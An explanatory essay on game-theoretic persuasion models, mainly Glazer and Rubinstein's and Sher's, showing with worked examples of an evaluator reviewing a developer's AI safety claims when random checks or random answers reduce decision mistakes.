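# Whether a receiver gains from randomising its response to a sender's claims

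## The question and what a receiver can randomise

In game theory, a persuasion problem involves two parties. One knows facts that the other doesn't and wants a favourable decision. The other makes the decision and wants it to fit the facts. Economists have built formal models of such problems since about 1980, for settings that range from job interviews to insurance claims.

Suppose a developer tells an evaluator that its new AI system is safe to release. The developer has run tests that the evaluator has not seen, and it wants approval whatever those tests showed. The evaluator must accept or reject, and has time only to read a few documents and repeat a test or two. Before the developer says anything, the evaluator can settle how it will respond, and it can randomise part of that response. For example, it might accept a certain kind of report seven times in ten, or choose at random which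 test to repeat. The question is when randomising leads to better decisions than a fixed rule.

### Claims, evidence and mistakes

The developer is the *sender*, who makes claims and wants a favourable decision. The evaluator is the *receiver*, who hears the claims and decides. The sender's *type* is what the sender knows and the receiver does not, which here is how the system behaves and what the tests found. The receiver should accept some types and reject the rest, but knows only how likely each type is.

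*Hard evidence* is a statement that the sender can make only if it is true, such as a document that nobody can forge. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, formalise this by giving each type x a set σ(x) of statements it can make. Making statement s proves only that the sender is one of the types whose set contains s. A sender that can show a document when it has one may still be unable to prove that it lacks one. For example, a developer can produce a failed test from its files, but may have no way to prove that there were no failures if its record is clean. *Cheap talk* is a statement that every type can make freely, such as "We tested this thoroughly" with no evidence attached.

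The receiver's rule assigns each statement s a probability f(s) of acceptance. A *deterministic rule* always gives the same response to a given statement. *Commitment* is the receiver's ability to fix the rule in advance and keep to it after hearing the sender. The sender knows the rule and picks the available statement most likely to be accepted.

The *mistake probability* is the chance that the receiver accepts what it should reject or rejects what it should accept. Suppose that 60 systems in 100 are safe, and that 54 of the safe ones and 10 of the unsafe ones come with a favourable test report. If the evaluator accepts every developer who shows the report and rejects the rest, it rejects 6 safe systems and accepts 10 unsafe ones, so its mistake probability is 16 per cent. This counts both kinds of mistake equally, which looks wrong for a dangerous system. Glazer and Rubinstein point out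 that one can give mistakes about each type a different weight without changing their analysis.

### Random answers and random checks

An evaluator can randomise its final answer or its scrutiny. In a *random answer*, it accepts a given submission with some probability strictly between 0 and 1. In a *random check*, it randomises which of the developer's claims it verifies, whether it verifies any at all, or the date on which it turns up.

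A random answer and a random check both leave the developer unsure of the outcome, but they affect types differently. A random answer gives the same odds to everyone who makes the same statement. If a safe and an unsafe developer both show the favourable report, a coin toss on the report helps or hurts them alike. With a random check, the odds depend on whether the developer's claims are true. A developer whose claims are all true passes whichever one the evaluator checks, while a developer with one false claim passes only if the evaluator checks another.

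In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a receiver who hears cheap talk and can then check one fact. They find that randomising which fact to check often lowers the probability of a mistake. In their 2006 paper, they describe this lottery as a "verification device". The sender must describe all the facts before learning which one the receiver will check, so the receiver draws out more information than it verifies.

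### Why a lone decision-maker gains nothing from a coin

Go back to the favourable report and let the evaluator accept it with probability q, rejecting everyone who cannot show it. Hold fixed who shows the report. Out of 100 systems, the evaluator now wrongly rejects the 6 safe ones without a report and 54(1 − q) of those with one, and it wrongly accepts 10q unsafe ones. The total is

6 + 54(1 − q) + 10q = 60 − 44q.

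This is a straight line in q, so over an interval it is always lowest at one end. Here that end is q = 1, which gives 16 mistakes, compared with 38 for a fair coin. Matching the odds of acceptance to the evaluator's confidence also does worse than q = 1. The evaluator's *posterior*, its probability that the claim is true after seeing the evidence, is 54/64, or about 84 per cent. If it accepts 84 per cent of the reports, it makes about 23 mistakes.

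Changing the stakes changes which end of the line is better, but the line stays straight. If releasing an unsafe system is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, the expected loss becomes 60 + 46q and the evaluator should reject everybody. At a ratio of exactly 5.4 the line is flat, so every q gives the same expected loss and randomising neither helps nor hurts. *Why Be Random?* describes this as the familiar view in Bayesian decision theory, that a random choice is permissible only between options that look equally attractive.

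The argument also applies to checks. Suppose the evaluator's expected loss is 10 if it repeats test A and 14 if it repeats test B. Choosing one of them at random then gives an expected loss between 10 and 14, so the evaluator should repeat test A every time if the developer's behaviour never changes.

The analysis depends on the assumption that the decision-maker values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its payoffs. People do not always do so. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, reports that a significant fraction of experimental subjects prefer a certain $2 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $10 million, an 89 per cent chance of $2 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same subjects prefer a 10 per cent chance of $10 million to an 11 per cent chance of $2 million. Under the assumption, no assignment of payoffs to the sums of money fits both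 choices. However, the choices were hypothetical, and few such inconsistencies appear in experiments with real, affordable stakes. Osborne calls the evidence suggestive and keeps the assumption, as most of game theory does.

Another exception arises when a decision-maker is cautious about her own probabilities. *A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) models someone who gives up some expected performance for a guarantee that holds even if her beliefs are wrong. She can strictly prefer to randomise, chiefly when the sample is large and the guarantee matters a great deal to her. This is less of a departure than it seems, because someone who plans for the worst case reasons as if an opponent would see her plan and reply to it, and so is not quite deciding alone.

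A receiver who weighs outcomes by their probabilities can therefore gain from randomising only if it changes what the sender does. The line 60 − 44q holds only while the same developers keep showing the same report. A different rule may lead some of them to show another document, admit a weakness, or fix the system before submitting it. *In Defense of Randomization* describes a simple case from statistics where one person collects a sample and another makes a decision based on it. Letting the collector choose the sample freely causes problems, and the decision-maker maximises expected utility by requiring a random one.

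### Committing to a lottery and mixing in equilibrium

A small game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) lets us measure the gain. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a course of action, and the other responds after seeing it. Conitzer gives only the numbers, but they can be read as a story about an evaluator checking a developer. Each cell lists the evaluator's payoff first and the developer's second.

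| | Developer cuts corners | Developer takes care |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator skips the check | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Evaluator checks | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Checking lowers the evaluator's payoff by 1 whatever the developer does, and careful work by the developer raises it by 2. Without commitment, the evaluator will skip the check. The developer foresees this and cuts corners, so the evaluator gets 1. If the evaluator commits to checking every time, the developer takes care and the evaluator gets 2.

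Now suppose the evaluator commits to checking with probability 0.51. The developer expects 0.51 from taking care and 0.49 from cutting corners, so it still takes care. The evaluator gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, and it can get as close to 2.5 as it likes by moving the probability closer to one half. This is consistent with the straight-line argument, because the evaluator would still do best never to check a developer who takes care regardless. Randomising beats constant checking because checking slightly more than half the time is enough to keep the developer careful, and the evaluator gets 3 instead of 2 whenever it doesn't check.

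The developer must not learn the result of the draw before it acts. If the evaluator tosses a fair coin in public and commits to the action the coin selects, the developer responds to that action, and the evaluator's expected payoff is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. Conitzer observes that a leader never gains by randomising over which fixed action to commit to.

The evaluator must also keep its word. A *credible rule* is one that the receiver would still want to follow after hearing the sender's statement. The lottery fails the analogous test, because once the developer has done careful work, the evaluator would rather skip the check and collect 3. Something outside the game therefore has to hold the evaluator to the lottery. Glazer and Rubinstein mention the wish to maintain a reputation, which seems plausible for an evaluator who will see many developers and less so for one who will see a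 single case.

The lottery is also unstable at the probability where it does best. When the evaluator checks exactly half the time, the developer is indifferent between taking care and cutting corners. The evaluator gets 2.5 if the developer takes care and 0.5 if it cuts corners. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a fixed action with a stable response or a lottery at which the follower has another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. In practice, the evaluator can avoid this instability by checking somewhat more than half the time. If it checks six times in ten, it gets 2.4, only 0.1 below the limit, and the developer loses 0.2 by cutting corners. How much more often it should check depends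 on how well it knows the developer's payoffs, which in practice is probably not very well.

A *mixed strategy in equilibrium* is something else, although it also involves playing at random. Here nobody commits, and each player's behaviour must be a best reply to the other's. Osborne's example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 does so with probability q, player 1 wins with probability

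1 − q + p(2q − 1).

This is again a straight line in p. Player 1 should always show heads if q is above ½ and always show tails if q is below ½. Player 1 can be willing to mix only at q = ½, where every p gives the same chance of winning. So in equilibrium player 1 gains nothing from mixing itself, but its 50–50 mixture matters because it leaves player 2 with nothing to exploit. Osborne adds that the same pattern results without anyone randomising if half the people who play each role always show heads and the other half always show tails.

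Likewise, a receiver who hears a message and then sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects, without having committed to do so, must be indifferent between the two actions if it is replying optimally. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) uses this point in a proof. The evaluator in the checking game, by contrast, would rather skip the check, but it sticks to its lottery because the lottery influences how the developer responds.

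The two kinds of randomising give the same payoff where the players' interests are strictly opposed. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces "rock" loses to an opponent who responds with paper, but announcing that one will play each option a third of the time neither helps nor hurts. In other games, being able to commit to a lottery can help the leader and never hurts it, at least if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium mixture and do no worse than before. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) establishes a version of this result that compares the whole range of payoffs a leader can end up with.

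### Where the models differ

Whether a receiver gains from randomising depends on the details of the problem, four of which vary across the main models. The first is what the sender can prove. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model, the sender selects hard evidence and the receiver only answers, and some deterministic rule always does as well as any random one. In their 2004 model, the sender can only talk and the receiver does the verifying. The second is the number of possible answers. An evaluator who can also grant a restricted release has more ways to treat types differently than one who must say yes or no. The third is who chooses the test. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender chooses a test in advance and the receiver sees its result, so the power to commit lies with the sender. The fourth is whether the receiver can punish lies. The listener in the 2004 model cannot, so a sender who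 expects a rejection loses nothing by lying. If the receiver can impose a large enough fine, even occasional checks can deter false claims.

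## Accepting or rejecting on evidence the sender selects

A developer knows all its test results but often chooses only a few to show an evaluator, who then answers yes or no. Glazer and Rubinstein model this situation in their 2006 paper, and their proof shows why the evaluator does not need to randomise its answer.

A statement can be a bundle of documents. If the receiver has time to read only two documents, the set σ(x) contains every bundle of up to two that type x possesses. Since the sender picks the statement with the best odds, type x gains acceptance with probability

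α(x) = the largest value of f(s) among the statements s in σ(x).

The receiver accepts type x with probability α(x). It should accept good types and reject bad ones, so the probability of a mistake is 1 − α(x) for a good type and α(x) for a bad one. An optimal rule minimises the overall probability of a mistake.

### Turning a random rule into a fixed one

Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 developers, who differ in the best document they have. It accepts a developer with probability 0.8 if they show an outside audit and with probability 0.3 if they show an internal test report, and it rejects anyone who shows neither.

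| Best document available | Safe | Unsafe | Chance of acceptance | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 30 | 5 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Internal report | 20 | 25 | 0.3 | 21.5 |
| Neither | 5 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

The expected total is 36.5 mistakes. To improve the rule, the evaluator can start with the lowest acceptance probability strictly between 0 and 1, which here is 0.3. Among the developers whose best chance of acceptance is 0.3, more are unsafe than safe, so the evaluator should lower that probability to 0. These developers have no other evidence that would be accepted, so the evaluator now rejects all 45 of them and makes 20 mistakes on them instead of 21.5.

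If most of them had been safe, the evaluator would have raised their chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the next value in use. This would not have affected anyone else, because developers with an audit would still have had a 0.8 chance and developers with neither document could not have used the report.

Either change removes one fractional probability without adding mistakes, so the evaluator can repeat the step until none is left. In the example, 0.8 is the only fractional probability remaining. The developers who rely on it are mostly safe, so the evaluator raises it to 1, which reduces the mistakes in that group from 10 to 5. The evaluator now accepts every audit and nothing else, and makes 30 mistakes in total.

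Applying the same steps to an optimal random rule produces a deterministic rule that is also optimal, which is Glazer and Rubinstein's Proposition 1. With infinitely many types, an optimal rule may not exist, but deterministic rules can still get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible mistake probability. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) give a similar proof in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, working down from the highest acceptance probability.

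In general, let a be the lowest fractional probability and b the next value above it, or 1 if there is none. Let G and B be the probabilities of the good and bad types whose best chance is a. Moving a to some other value c between 0 and b changes the mistake probability by

(c − a)(B − G).

This is a straight line in c, so one of its ends is at least as good as a. For a lone decision-maker, the line stayed straight only because nobody reacted to the rule. Here the sender does react, but its choice depends only on the order of the acceptance probabilities, which stays the same as long as c lies between 0 and b. If the evaluator were more likely to accept a report than an audit, developers with both would switch to the report and the formula would no longer hold.

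Another way to see this is to let the evaluator draw a number u at random between 0 and 1 and accept a document if its acceptance probability is at least u. Audits still succeed eight times in ten and reports three times in ten, so this is the original random rule in another form. But each value of u gives a fixed rule:

- If u is at most 0.3, the evaluator accepts audits and reports and makes 35 mistakes.
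- If u is between 0.3 and 0.8, it accepts only audits and makes 30.
- If u is above 0.8, it rejects everyone and makes 55.

Weighted by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, these average 36.5, as before. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it, so one of the fixed rules must do at least as well as the lottery. The argument works because a developer's best document is the same whatever u turns out to be, so the developer would gain nothing by learning u. In the checking game of the previous section, by contrast, a developer who learned the draw would have cut corners whenever no check was coming.

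### Five facts, of which the sender can show two

One of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples shows how much a well-chosen fixed rule can achieve. Five independent facts are each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to the sender. The receiver should accept if at least three are favourable, but the sender can show at most two. The facts could be the results of five safety tests that a system passes or fails, with an evaluator who has time to read only two. The 32 possible combinations of results are equally likely, and the developer deserves acceptance in 16 of them.

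| What the evaluator accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Mistake probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 16 | 16/32 |
| Any two passes | 10 | 0 | 10/32 |
| Passes on neighbouring tests (1–2, 2–3, 3–4 or 4–5) | 4 | 1 | 5/32 |
| Two passes within {1, 2, 3} or within {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4/32 |

If the evaluator accepts any two passes, it accepts every developer with exactly two, and there are ten such combinations. Requiring the two tests to be neighbours cuts this to four, but the evaluator then rejects a deserving developer who passed only tests 1, 3 and 5. Dividing the tests into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requiring two passes from the same group avoids that mistake, because any three passes include such a pair. Among developers with exactly two passes, the evaluator then accepts only those with 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 or 4–5.

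An evaluator who finds two passes unconvincing might instead accept any pair with probability q. It would then wrongly reject 16(1 − q) combinations and wrongly accept 10q, which gives a mistake probability of

(16 − 6q)/32.

This is lowest at q = 1, where it equals 10/32, compared with 13/32 for a fair coin. Lowering q hurts deserving and undeserving developers in the same proportion, whereas the grouping rule excludes six undeserving combinations and no deserving ones.

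No rule for answering can bring the chance of a mistake below 4/32. Suppose a deserving developer passed only tests 1, 2 and 3, and three undeserving developers each passed only a different two of those tests. Whatever the deserving developer shows, at least one of the others can show too. If the evaluator accepts the deserving developer with probability α, it must accept one of the others with at least that probability, so the four chances of a mistake add up to at least (1 − α) + α = 1.

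There are ten such comparisons, one for each way of passing exactly three tests, and each combination with exactly two passes appears in three of them. Let T be the expected number of mistakes among the ten combinations with three passes, and D the expected number among the ten with two passes. Adding the comparisons gives T + 3D ≥ 10. By Proposition 1, we need only consider fixed rules, for which T and D are whole numbers, so T + D is at least 4.

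Proposition 2 turns this reasoning into a general method. Each list consists of a good type and a minimal set of bad types that can, between them, make all of the good type's statements. The receiver chooses which types to get wrong so that every list contains at least one mistake and the total probability of the chosen types is as small as possible. Some fixed rule has exactly this probability of error.

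The method is simple to state but can be slow to carry out. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, proves that finding the best fixed rule is NP-hard, so a quick method that worked in every case would also yield quick methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. Even approximating the best rule well can be hard. An evaluator who always accepts or always rejects, whichever is better, makes the right decision at least half the time, but Hoefer and colleagues show that guaranteeing appreciably more than half of the best achievable success rate is also NP-hard in general.

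The grouping rule is also somewhat arbitrary. The evaluator accepts passes on tests 1 and 2 but rejects passes on tests 3 and 4, although the two pairs are equally informative. Any other division into a group of three and a group of two would work as well, provided the developer knows which one applies. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that people may rely on familiar categories. For example, if the five facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, the listener could require two supporters of the same gender.

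### Would the receiver keep to the rule?

So far we have assumed that the evaluator can commit to its rule. This mattered in the checking game because the evaluator wanted to abandon its lottery once the developer had taken care. That problem does not arise here if the number of types is finite, because every optimal rule is then credible (Proposition 3).

Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate the issue with the example of a television producer who wants a guest with strong views. The candidate is a hawk or a dove with probability 0.2 each, and a pretender or an ignorant person with probability 0.3 each. A pretender can sound like a hawk or a dove, while an ignorant person can only stay silent. The producer wants to invite only hawks and doves.

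Suppose the producer hears a dovish statement and only rules out everyone who could not have made it. That leaves doves, with probability 0.2, and pretenders, with probability 0.3, so she turns the candidate down. She does the same after a hawkish statement, so she invites nobody and makes a mistake with probability 0.4. If she commits to inviting anyone who makes either statement, her only mistake is to invite pretenders, and the probability of a mistake falls to 0.3.

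Whether she would want to keep this commitment depends on what pretenders say. If they all sound dovish, a dovish candidate is more likely to be a pretender than a dove, and she would rather back out. If half sound dovish and half hawkish, the probability of drawing a real dove is 0.2 and that of drawing a dovish-sounding pretender is 0.15. A dovish candidate is then a real dove with probability 4/7, so she is happy to send the invitation. The naive producer wrongly counted all the pretenders against both statements, although each pretender makes only one.

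Pretenders are willing to split this way because both statements get them invited. The split does not have to be even, although Glazer and Rubinstein describe the even split as a knife-edge condition. Anything from one third to two thirds of the pretenders could sound dovish, since neither statement would then come from more pretenders than genuine candidates.

The general proof represents each statement as a bridge over a river. Only some travellers are welcome on the other side, and each can use only certain bridges. The decision-maker opens and closes bridges to make the number of welcome arrivals minus unwelcome ones as large as possible. If unwelcome travellers outnumber welcome ones on an open bridge, some of the unwelcome ones may be able to move to another open bridge where welcome travellers are in the majority, possibly through a chain of such moves. They lose nothing by moving,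 because they still get across.

If these moves can leave every open bridge without a majority of unwelcome travellers, the decision-maker has no reason to close any of them. If they cannot, some group of open bridges must have a majority of unwelcome travellers, none of whom can cross by an open bridge outside the group. Closing that group would stop more unwelcome travellers than welcome ones, so the original plan was not optimal. A similar argument applies to closed bridges where most travellers are welcome.

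Because the sender chooses what to show, the receiver can also do better by setting a higher standard than the evidence alone would suggest. In another of their examples, a sender has done two tasks and scored between 0 and 1 on each, with every score equally likely. The receiver should accept if the scores total at least 1, but the sender can show only one. Accepting any score above ½ leads to a mistake a quarter of the time. Accepting only scores above ⅔ reduces this to one sixth, the lowest possible.

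The receiver would choose the same bar even without committing to it. A sender shows its better score, t, so the hidden score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to t. When t is above ½, the chance that the hidden score is at least 1 − t is 2 − 1/t. This chance exceeds one half only if t is above ⅔.

Proposition 3 shows that an equilibrium with the optimal rule exists, but the evaluator and developers may end up in a worse one. Hoefer and colleagues give an example that fits the evaluator's situation. Half of all developers are safe. Safe developers can show either an audit or a report, and unsafe ones can show only the report. The evaluator could avoid every mistake by accepting audits and rejecting reports. But if safe developers all show the report, it comes from safe and unsafe developers equally often, so the evaluator may as well accept it. Safe developers then have no reason to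 show the audit, and the evaluator makes the right decision only half the time. Announcing a binding rule in advance would prevent this, so commitment can still help bring about the better equilibrium.

Glazer and Rubinstein knew of no general principle that explained why their optimal rules were credible, but *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart 2025) offers one. Roughly, commitment adds nothing if, after any small change to the optimal rule, the sender is still willing to give one of the responses that were best for the receiver under the original rule. In particular, this holds if the sender has finitely many choices and the receiver does equally well under all of the sender's best responses. The pretender satisfies this condition, because the producer invites him whichever statement he makes. The checking game does not, because the evaluator does much better under one of the developer's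 two best responses to the half-and-half lottery than under the other.

### What the result depends on

The threshold argument assumes that the sender cares only about the answer and that the receiver has only two possible answers. Glazer and Rubinstein give a case with three answers in which the optimal rule is not credible. *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher, 2011) identifies a concavity condition under which both results still hold with more than two answers. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) describes a class of problems with several senders in which commitment is also unnecessary and randomisation has no value.

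Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that every sender wants acceptance, but the argument for a fixed rule does not need this assumption. A sender who wanted rejection would choose the statement with the lowest acceptance probability, and that choice also depends only on the order of the probabilities.

The assumption that evidence costs the sender nothing to show matters much more. Suppose that 50 developers are safe and 50 are unsafe, and that any of them can produce a favourable report. Acceptance is worth 1 to each developer, and producing the report costs a safe developer 0.2 and an unsafe one 0.6, perhaps because the unsafe one has to search harder for flattering results. If the evaluator accepts every report, all 100 developers submit one and the evaluator makes 50 mistakes. Rejecting everyone also leads to 50 mistakes. But if it accepts each report with probability 0.55, only safe developers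 find a report worth producing. The evaluator then wrongly rejects 22.5 safe developers on average and accepts no unsafe ones. Randomising does better here than any fixed response because developers weigh the probability of acceptance against their costs.

Randomisation can also arise without commitment when evidence is costly. Honryo's *Essays on Communication in Game Theory* studies a sender who pays to reveal pieces of evidence one at a time to a decision-maker for whom delay is costly. In equilibrium, both must randomise.

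A fine for rejected applicants would have a similar effect to a cost, since a developer would apply only if its chance of success were high enough. The size of the probability also matters if the developer can change the facts, for example by making its system safer, because it will compare the cost of the work with the improvement in its odds.

The proof still works if some bad types can forge a document without expense or risk. Forgery then adds the document to the statements available to those types, which makes it weaker evidence. If forgery is expensive or might fail, the forger has to decide whether it is worth attempting, and the proof no longer applies.

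### Asking for evidence the sender did not choose

So far, the evaluator has also had to decide based on whatever evidence the developer selected. Sher compares this static arrangement with a dynamic one, in which the sender first describes its type and the receiver then asks for a particular piece of evidence. The exchange can help only if the receiver randomises its requests, because a sender that can predict the request might as well submit that evidence at the start.

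Randomising does help in the five-test example. Suppose the developer names three tests that it claims to have passed, and the evaluator picks two of them at random and asks for the results. A developer with three or more passes always succeeds. A developer with exactly two passes has to add a false claim and succeeds only if the evaluator asks for the two real ones, which happens one time in three. The expected number of mistakes is 10/3 out of 32, or about 10.4 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the grouping rule.

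The inequality T + 3D ≥ 10 shows that this is the best possible result. Sher proves that inequalities of this kind also hold for random requests, and the smallest value of T + D they allow is 10/3. Fixed rules cannot reach 10/3 because they make a whole number of mistakes. Sher also shows that a longer conversation does no better than a single random request if the sender can present no more evidence than before.

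His own example has three facts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a receiver who should accept if the number of ones is even. The sender can show one fact. The best fixed rule is to accept any 0, which leads to a mistake in 3 cases out of 8. If the receiver instead hears a description of all three facts and then asks to see one at random, a sender who should be rejected can always make the case look acceptable by lying about only one fact. The receiver catches that lie one time in three, so the probability of a mistake falls to ⅓.

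The best fixed rule can be hard to find, but a computer can efficiently find the best pattern of random requests by solving a linear programme. Sher proves that this pattern is credible too, meaning that the receiver would be willing to make the requests even without committing to them.

The receiver does not need random requests under a condition that Sher calls *foresight*. It holds if every good type has a piece of evidence that is hardest to fake, meaning that any bad type able to produce it could also produce everything else the good type can show. The receiver can then ask for that evidence, and some fixed rule is as good as any random one. For example, suppose a developer has results from tests of increasing difficulty, and any unsafe system that passes a hard test also passes all the easier ones. The evaluator then only needs to see the hardest test the system passed. The five tests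 have no such order. A developer that passed tests 1, 2 and 3 can show any two of those passes, but for each pair there is an undeserving developer that passed those two tests and no others.

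## Several claims and time to check one

An evaluator can also let a developer describe everything it knows and then verify part of the description. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study this arrangement when the sender's type consists of two facts and the receiver has time to check only one. For example, an employer may want to hire a worker only if he did well enough in his two previous jobs, but have time to interview just one of those employers.

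The sender begins by claiming a value for each of the two facts. This is cheap talk, so it can say anything. For each possible statement, the receiver has fixed in advance the probabilities with which it decides without checking, checks the first fact or checks the second. A check reveals the fact's true value, and the receiver then accepts or rejects. The sender knows these probabilities and makes the statement that gives it the best chance of acceptance.

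Since the receiver cannot punish lies, it should expect every undeserving sender to claim that it deserves acceptance.

### The L-principle

Suppose a system is safe only if both of its safeguards work. One developer has two working safeguards, another has only the first, and a third has only the second. All three claim that both work. If the evaluator checks the first safeguard and accepts when it works, it wrongly accepts the developer with only that safeguard. If it checks the second instead, it wrongly accepts the developer with only the second. If it rejects the claim unchecked, it wrongly rejects the developer whose safeguards both work. Whichever response the lottery selects, the evaluator misjudges at least one of the three developers, so their probabilities of being misjudged add up to at least 1.

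Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, because the three types form an L when plotted on a grid. In general, let (i, j) be a good type, and let (i, s) and (t, j) be bad types that each share one fact with it. Write μ for a type's mistake probability. After the statement that is best for (i, j), the receiver decides without a check with probability π₀, checks the first fact with probability π₁ and checks the second with probability π₂. Let α₀, α₁ and α₂ be the chances that it accepts (i, j) in each case. Then

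μ(i, j) = π₀(1 − α₀) + π₁(1 − α₁) + π₂(1 − α₂).

Type (i, s) can make the same statement and will look just like (i, j) unless the receiver checks the second fact. Its chance of acceptance is therefore at least π₀α₀ + π₁α₁. Likewise, type (t, j) can get at least π₀α₀ + π₂α₂. Adding the three gives

μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1 + π₀α₀ ≥ 1.

If a problem contains only one L, as with the two safeguards, the evaluator gains nothing by randomising. Its probabilities of error on the three types must add up to at least one, so it should put all of the error on the least likely type. If a system with only the first safeguard working is the rarest of the three, the evaluator should always check the first safeguard. Randomising can help only when several L's overlap.

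### Two values that should differ

Suppose a developer has hired two outside teams to attack its system and claims that they used different methods. There are I possible methods, and all I² combinations are equally likely. The evaluator wants to accept only if the methods differ, but has time to audit only one team. An audit is useless without the developer's statement, because learning that one team used method 3 leaves the other team's method as uncertain as before. In Glazer and Rubinstein's version, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them.

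The evaluator can ask the developer to name both methods and toss a fair coin to choose which team to audit. It accepts if the two named methods differ and the audit confirms the claim it checks. A developer whose teams used different methods always passes. A developer whose teams both used method 3 has to lie about one of them and passes half the time. There are I undeserving types of this kind, so the expected number of mistakes is I/2.

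No other rule does better. With three methods, the L-principle gives

μ(1, 2) + μ(1, 1) + μ(2, 2) ≥ 1,
μ(1, 3) + μ(1, 1) + μ(3, 3) ≥ 1,
μ(2, 3) + μ(2, 2) + μ(3, 3) ≥ 1.

No type appears in more than two of these inequalities, so the expected number of mistakes is at least 3/2. Adding the inequalities for every pair of methods gives a lower bound of I/2 in the same way.

A fixed rule makes nearly twice as many mistakes when there are many methods. Under a fixed rule, each type is either certain to succeed or certain to fail. Suppose the rule correctly rejects a developer whose teams both used method 3. For every other method j, the L-principle then requires the rule either to accept the developer with (j, j) or to reject the one with (3, j). That makes at least I − 1 mistakes. A rule that accepts anyone who can show that a team used something other than method 1 makes exactly this many. With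 ten methods, the comparison is:

| Rule | Expected mistakes among 100 types |
|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 10 |
| Accept anyone who shows a method other than method 1 | 9 |
| Hear both methods, then audit a team chosen by a fair coin | 5 |

It matters that the evaluator, not the developer, chooses the team. *Selected Facts* (Antic and Chakraborty, 2022) studies a sender who decides which facts to reveal to a receiver who accepts whenever acceptance is at least as likely to be right as wrong. In this example, a developer with methods (3, 3) and one with (3, 4) could each reveal only that its first team used method 3. If nobody else did so, the evaluator would consider the two equally likely and accept. The developers can pair every undeserving type with a deserving one in this way, so the evaluator accepts everyone and makes 10 mistakes.

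The coin does not help with the opposite claim, that both teams used the same method. For this claim there are I deserving types and I(I − 1) undeserving ones, and each undeserving type can get accepted half the time. With ten methods, the coin leads to 45 mistakes on average, while rejecting everyone leads to 10. Glazer and Rubinstein show that rejecting everyone is optimal whenever there are more than two methods.

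With three methods, this means 3 mistakes among 9 types, or a mistake probability of one third. A receiver who can check one of two facts never has to accept a higher probability than that. Let δ be the probability that the sender deserves acceptance. Rejecting everyone gives a mistake probability of δ, and the fair coin gives at most (1 − δ)/2. If δ is above one third, then (1 − δ)/2 is below one third, so at least one of the two rules keeps the mistake probability to one third or less.

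### Two facts out of three

Now suppose there are three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the developer deserves acceptance if at least two are true. The evaluator can still check only one. It asks the developer to name two true facts and tosses a fair coin to decide which to check. All four deserving types pass. The three types with exactly one true fact have to add a false one, so they pass half the time. The expected number of mistakes is 1.5 out of 8 types, or 18.75 per cent.

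The best fixed rule makes 2 mistakes, or 25 per cent. It accepts anyone who can show that fact 1 or fact 2 is true. Any two true facts include at least one of these, so the rule accepts every deserving developer. It also wrongly accepts developers for whom only fact 1 or only fact 2 is true.

Using the coin to decide whether to accept a developer would be much worse. The evaluator makes 3 mistakes if it accepts every developer who shows one true fact, and 3.5 if it accepts them only half the time.

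By the L-principle, 1.5 is again the minimum. Each type with exactly two true facts forms an L with the two types that have only one of those facts. There are three such L's, and each type with one true fact belongs to two of them. The arithmetic is the same as for the three methods.

### When one good value is enough

The sender in the previous section had two scores between 0 and 1 and deserved acceptance if they added up to at least 1. Accepting anyone who could show a score of at least ⅔ led to a mistake one sixth of the time. The L-principle shows that the receiver cannot improve on this by checking at random either.

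The possible pairs of scores form a square with sides of length 1. The rule is wrong in three triangles within this square, each with an area of 1/18. One contains deserving senders with both scores below ⅔, and the other two contain undeserving senders with one score of at least ⅔.

A sender with scores of 0.6 and 0.6 is deserving. Lowering either score by ⅓ gives an undeserving sender whose other score is unchanged, so the three senders form an L. Repeating this for every point in the triangle of deserving senders gives two more triangles of the same size. Under any rule, the mistakes in these three triangles add up to at least 1/18.

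A similar construction works for the undeserving senders whom the rule accepts. For example, (0.8, 0.1) forms an L with the deserving type (0.8, 0.43) and the undeserving type (0.13, 0.43). This gives nine triangles in all, none of which overlap. Any rule therefore has a total mistake probability of at least 3/18, or one sixth.

A fair coin does worse here. Half of all senders are undeserving, and each can pass half the time by reporting one true score and one false one, so the mistake probability is ¼. The receiver would do equally well by ignoring the sender's claims and accepting whenever the first score is at least ½. This fixed rule works better here than in the two-team example because a high score is itself good evidence that the sender is deserving, whereas no single attack method was evidence that the teams had used different ones.

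Proposition 5 generalises the example. It assumes that all pairs of scores in the square are equally likely and that a higher score never makes a deserving sender undeserving. It also assumes that the set of undeserving types is closed, non-empty and convex, so the average of two undeserving types is also undeserving. A fixed rule is then optimal. It sets a threshold for each score and accepts anyone who can show a score that meets its threshold. When both thresholds are below 1, a sender who only just meets one and misses the other is equally likely to be deserving or undeserving. The example with three facts shows that the result is limited to two.

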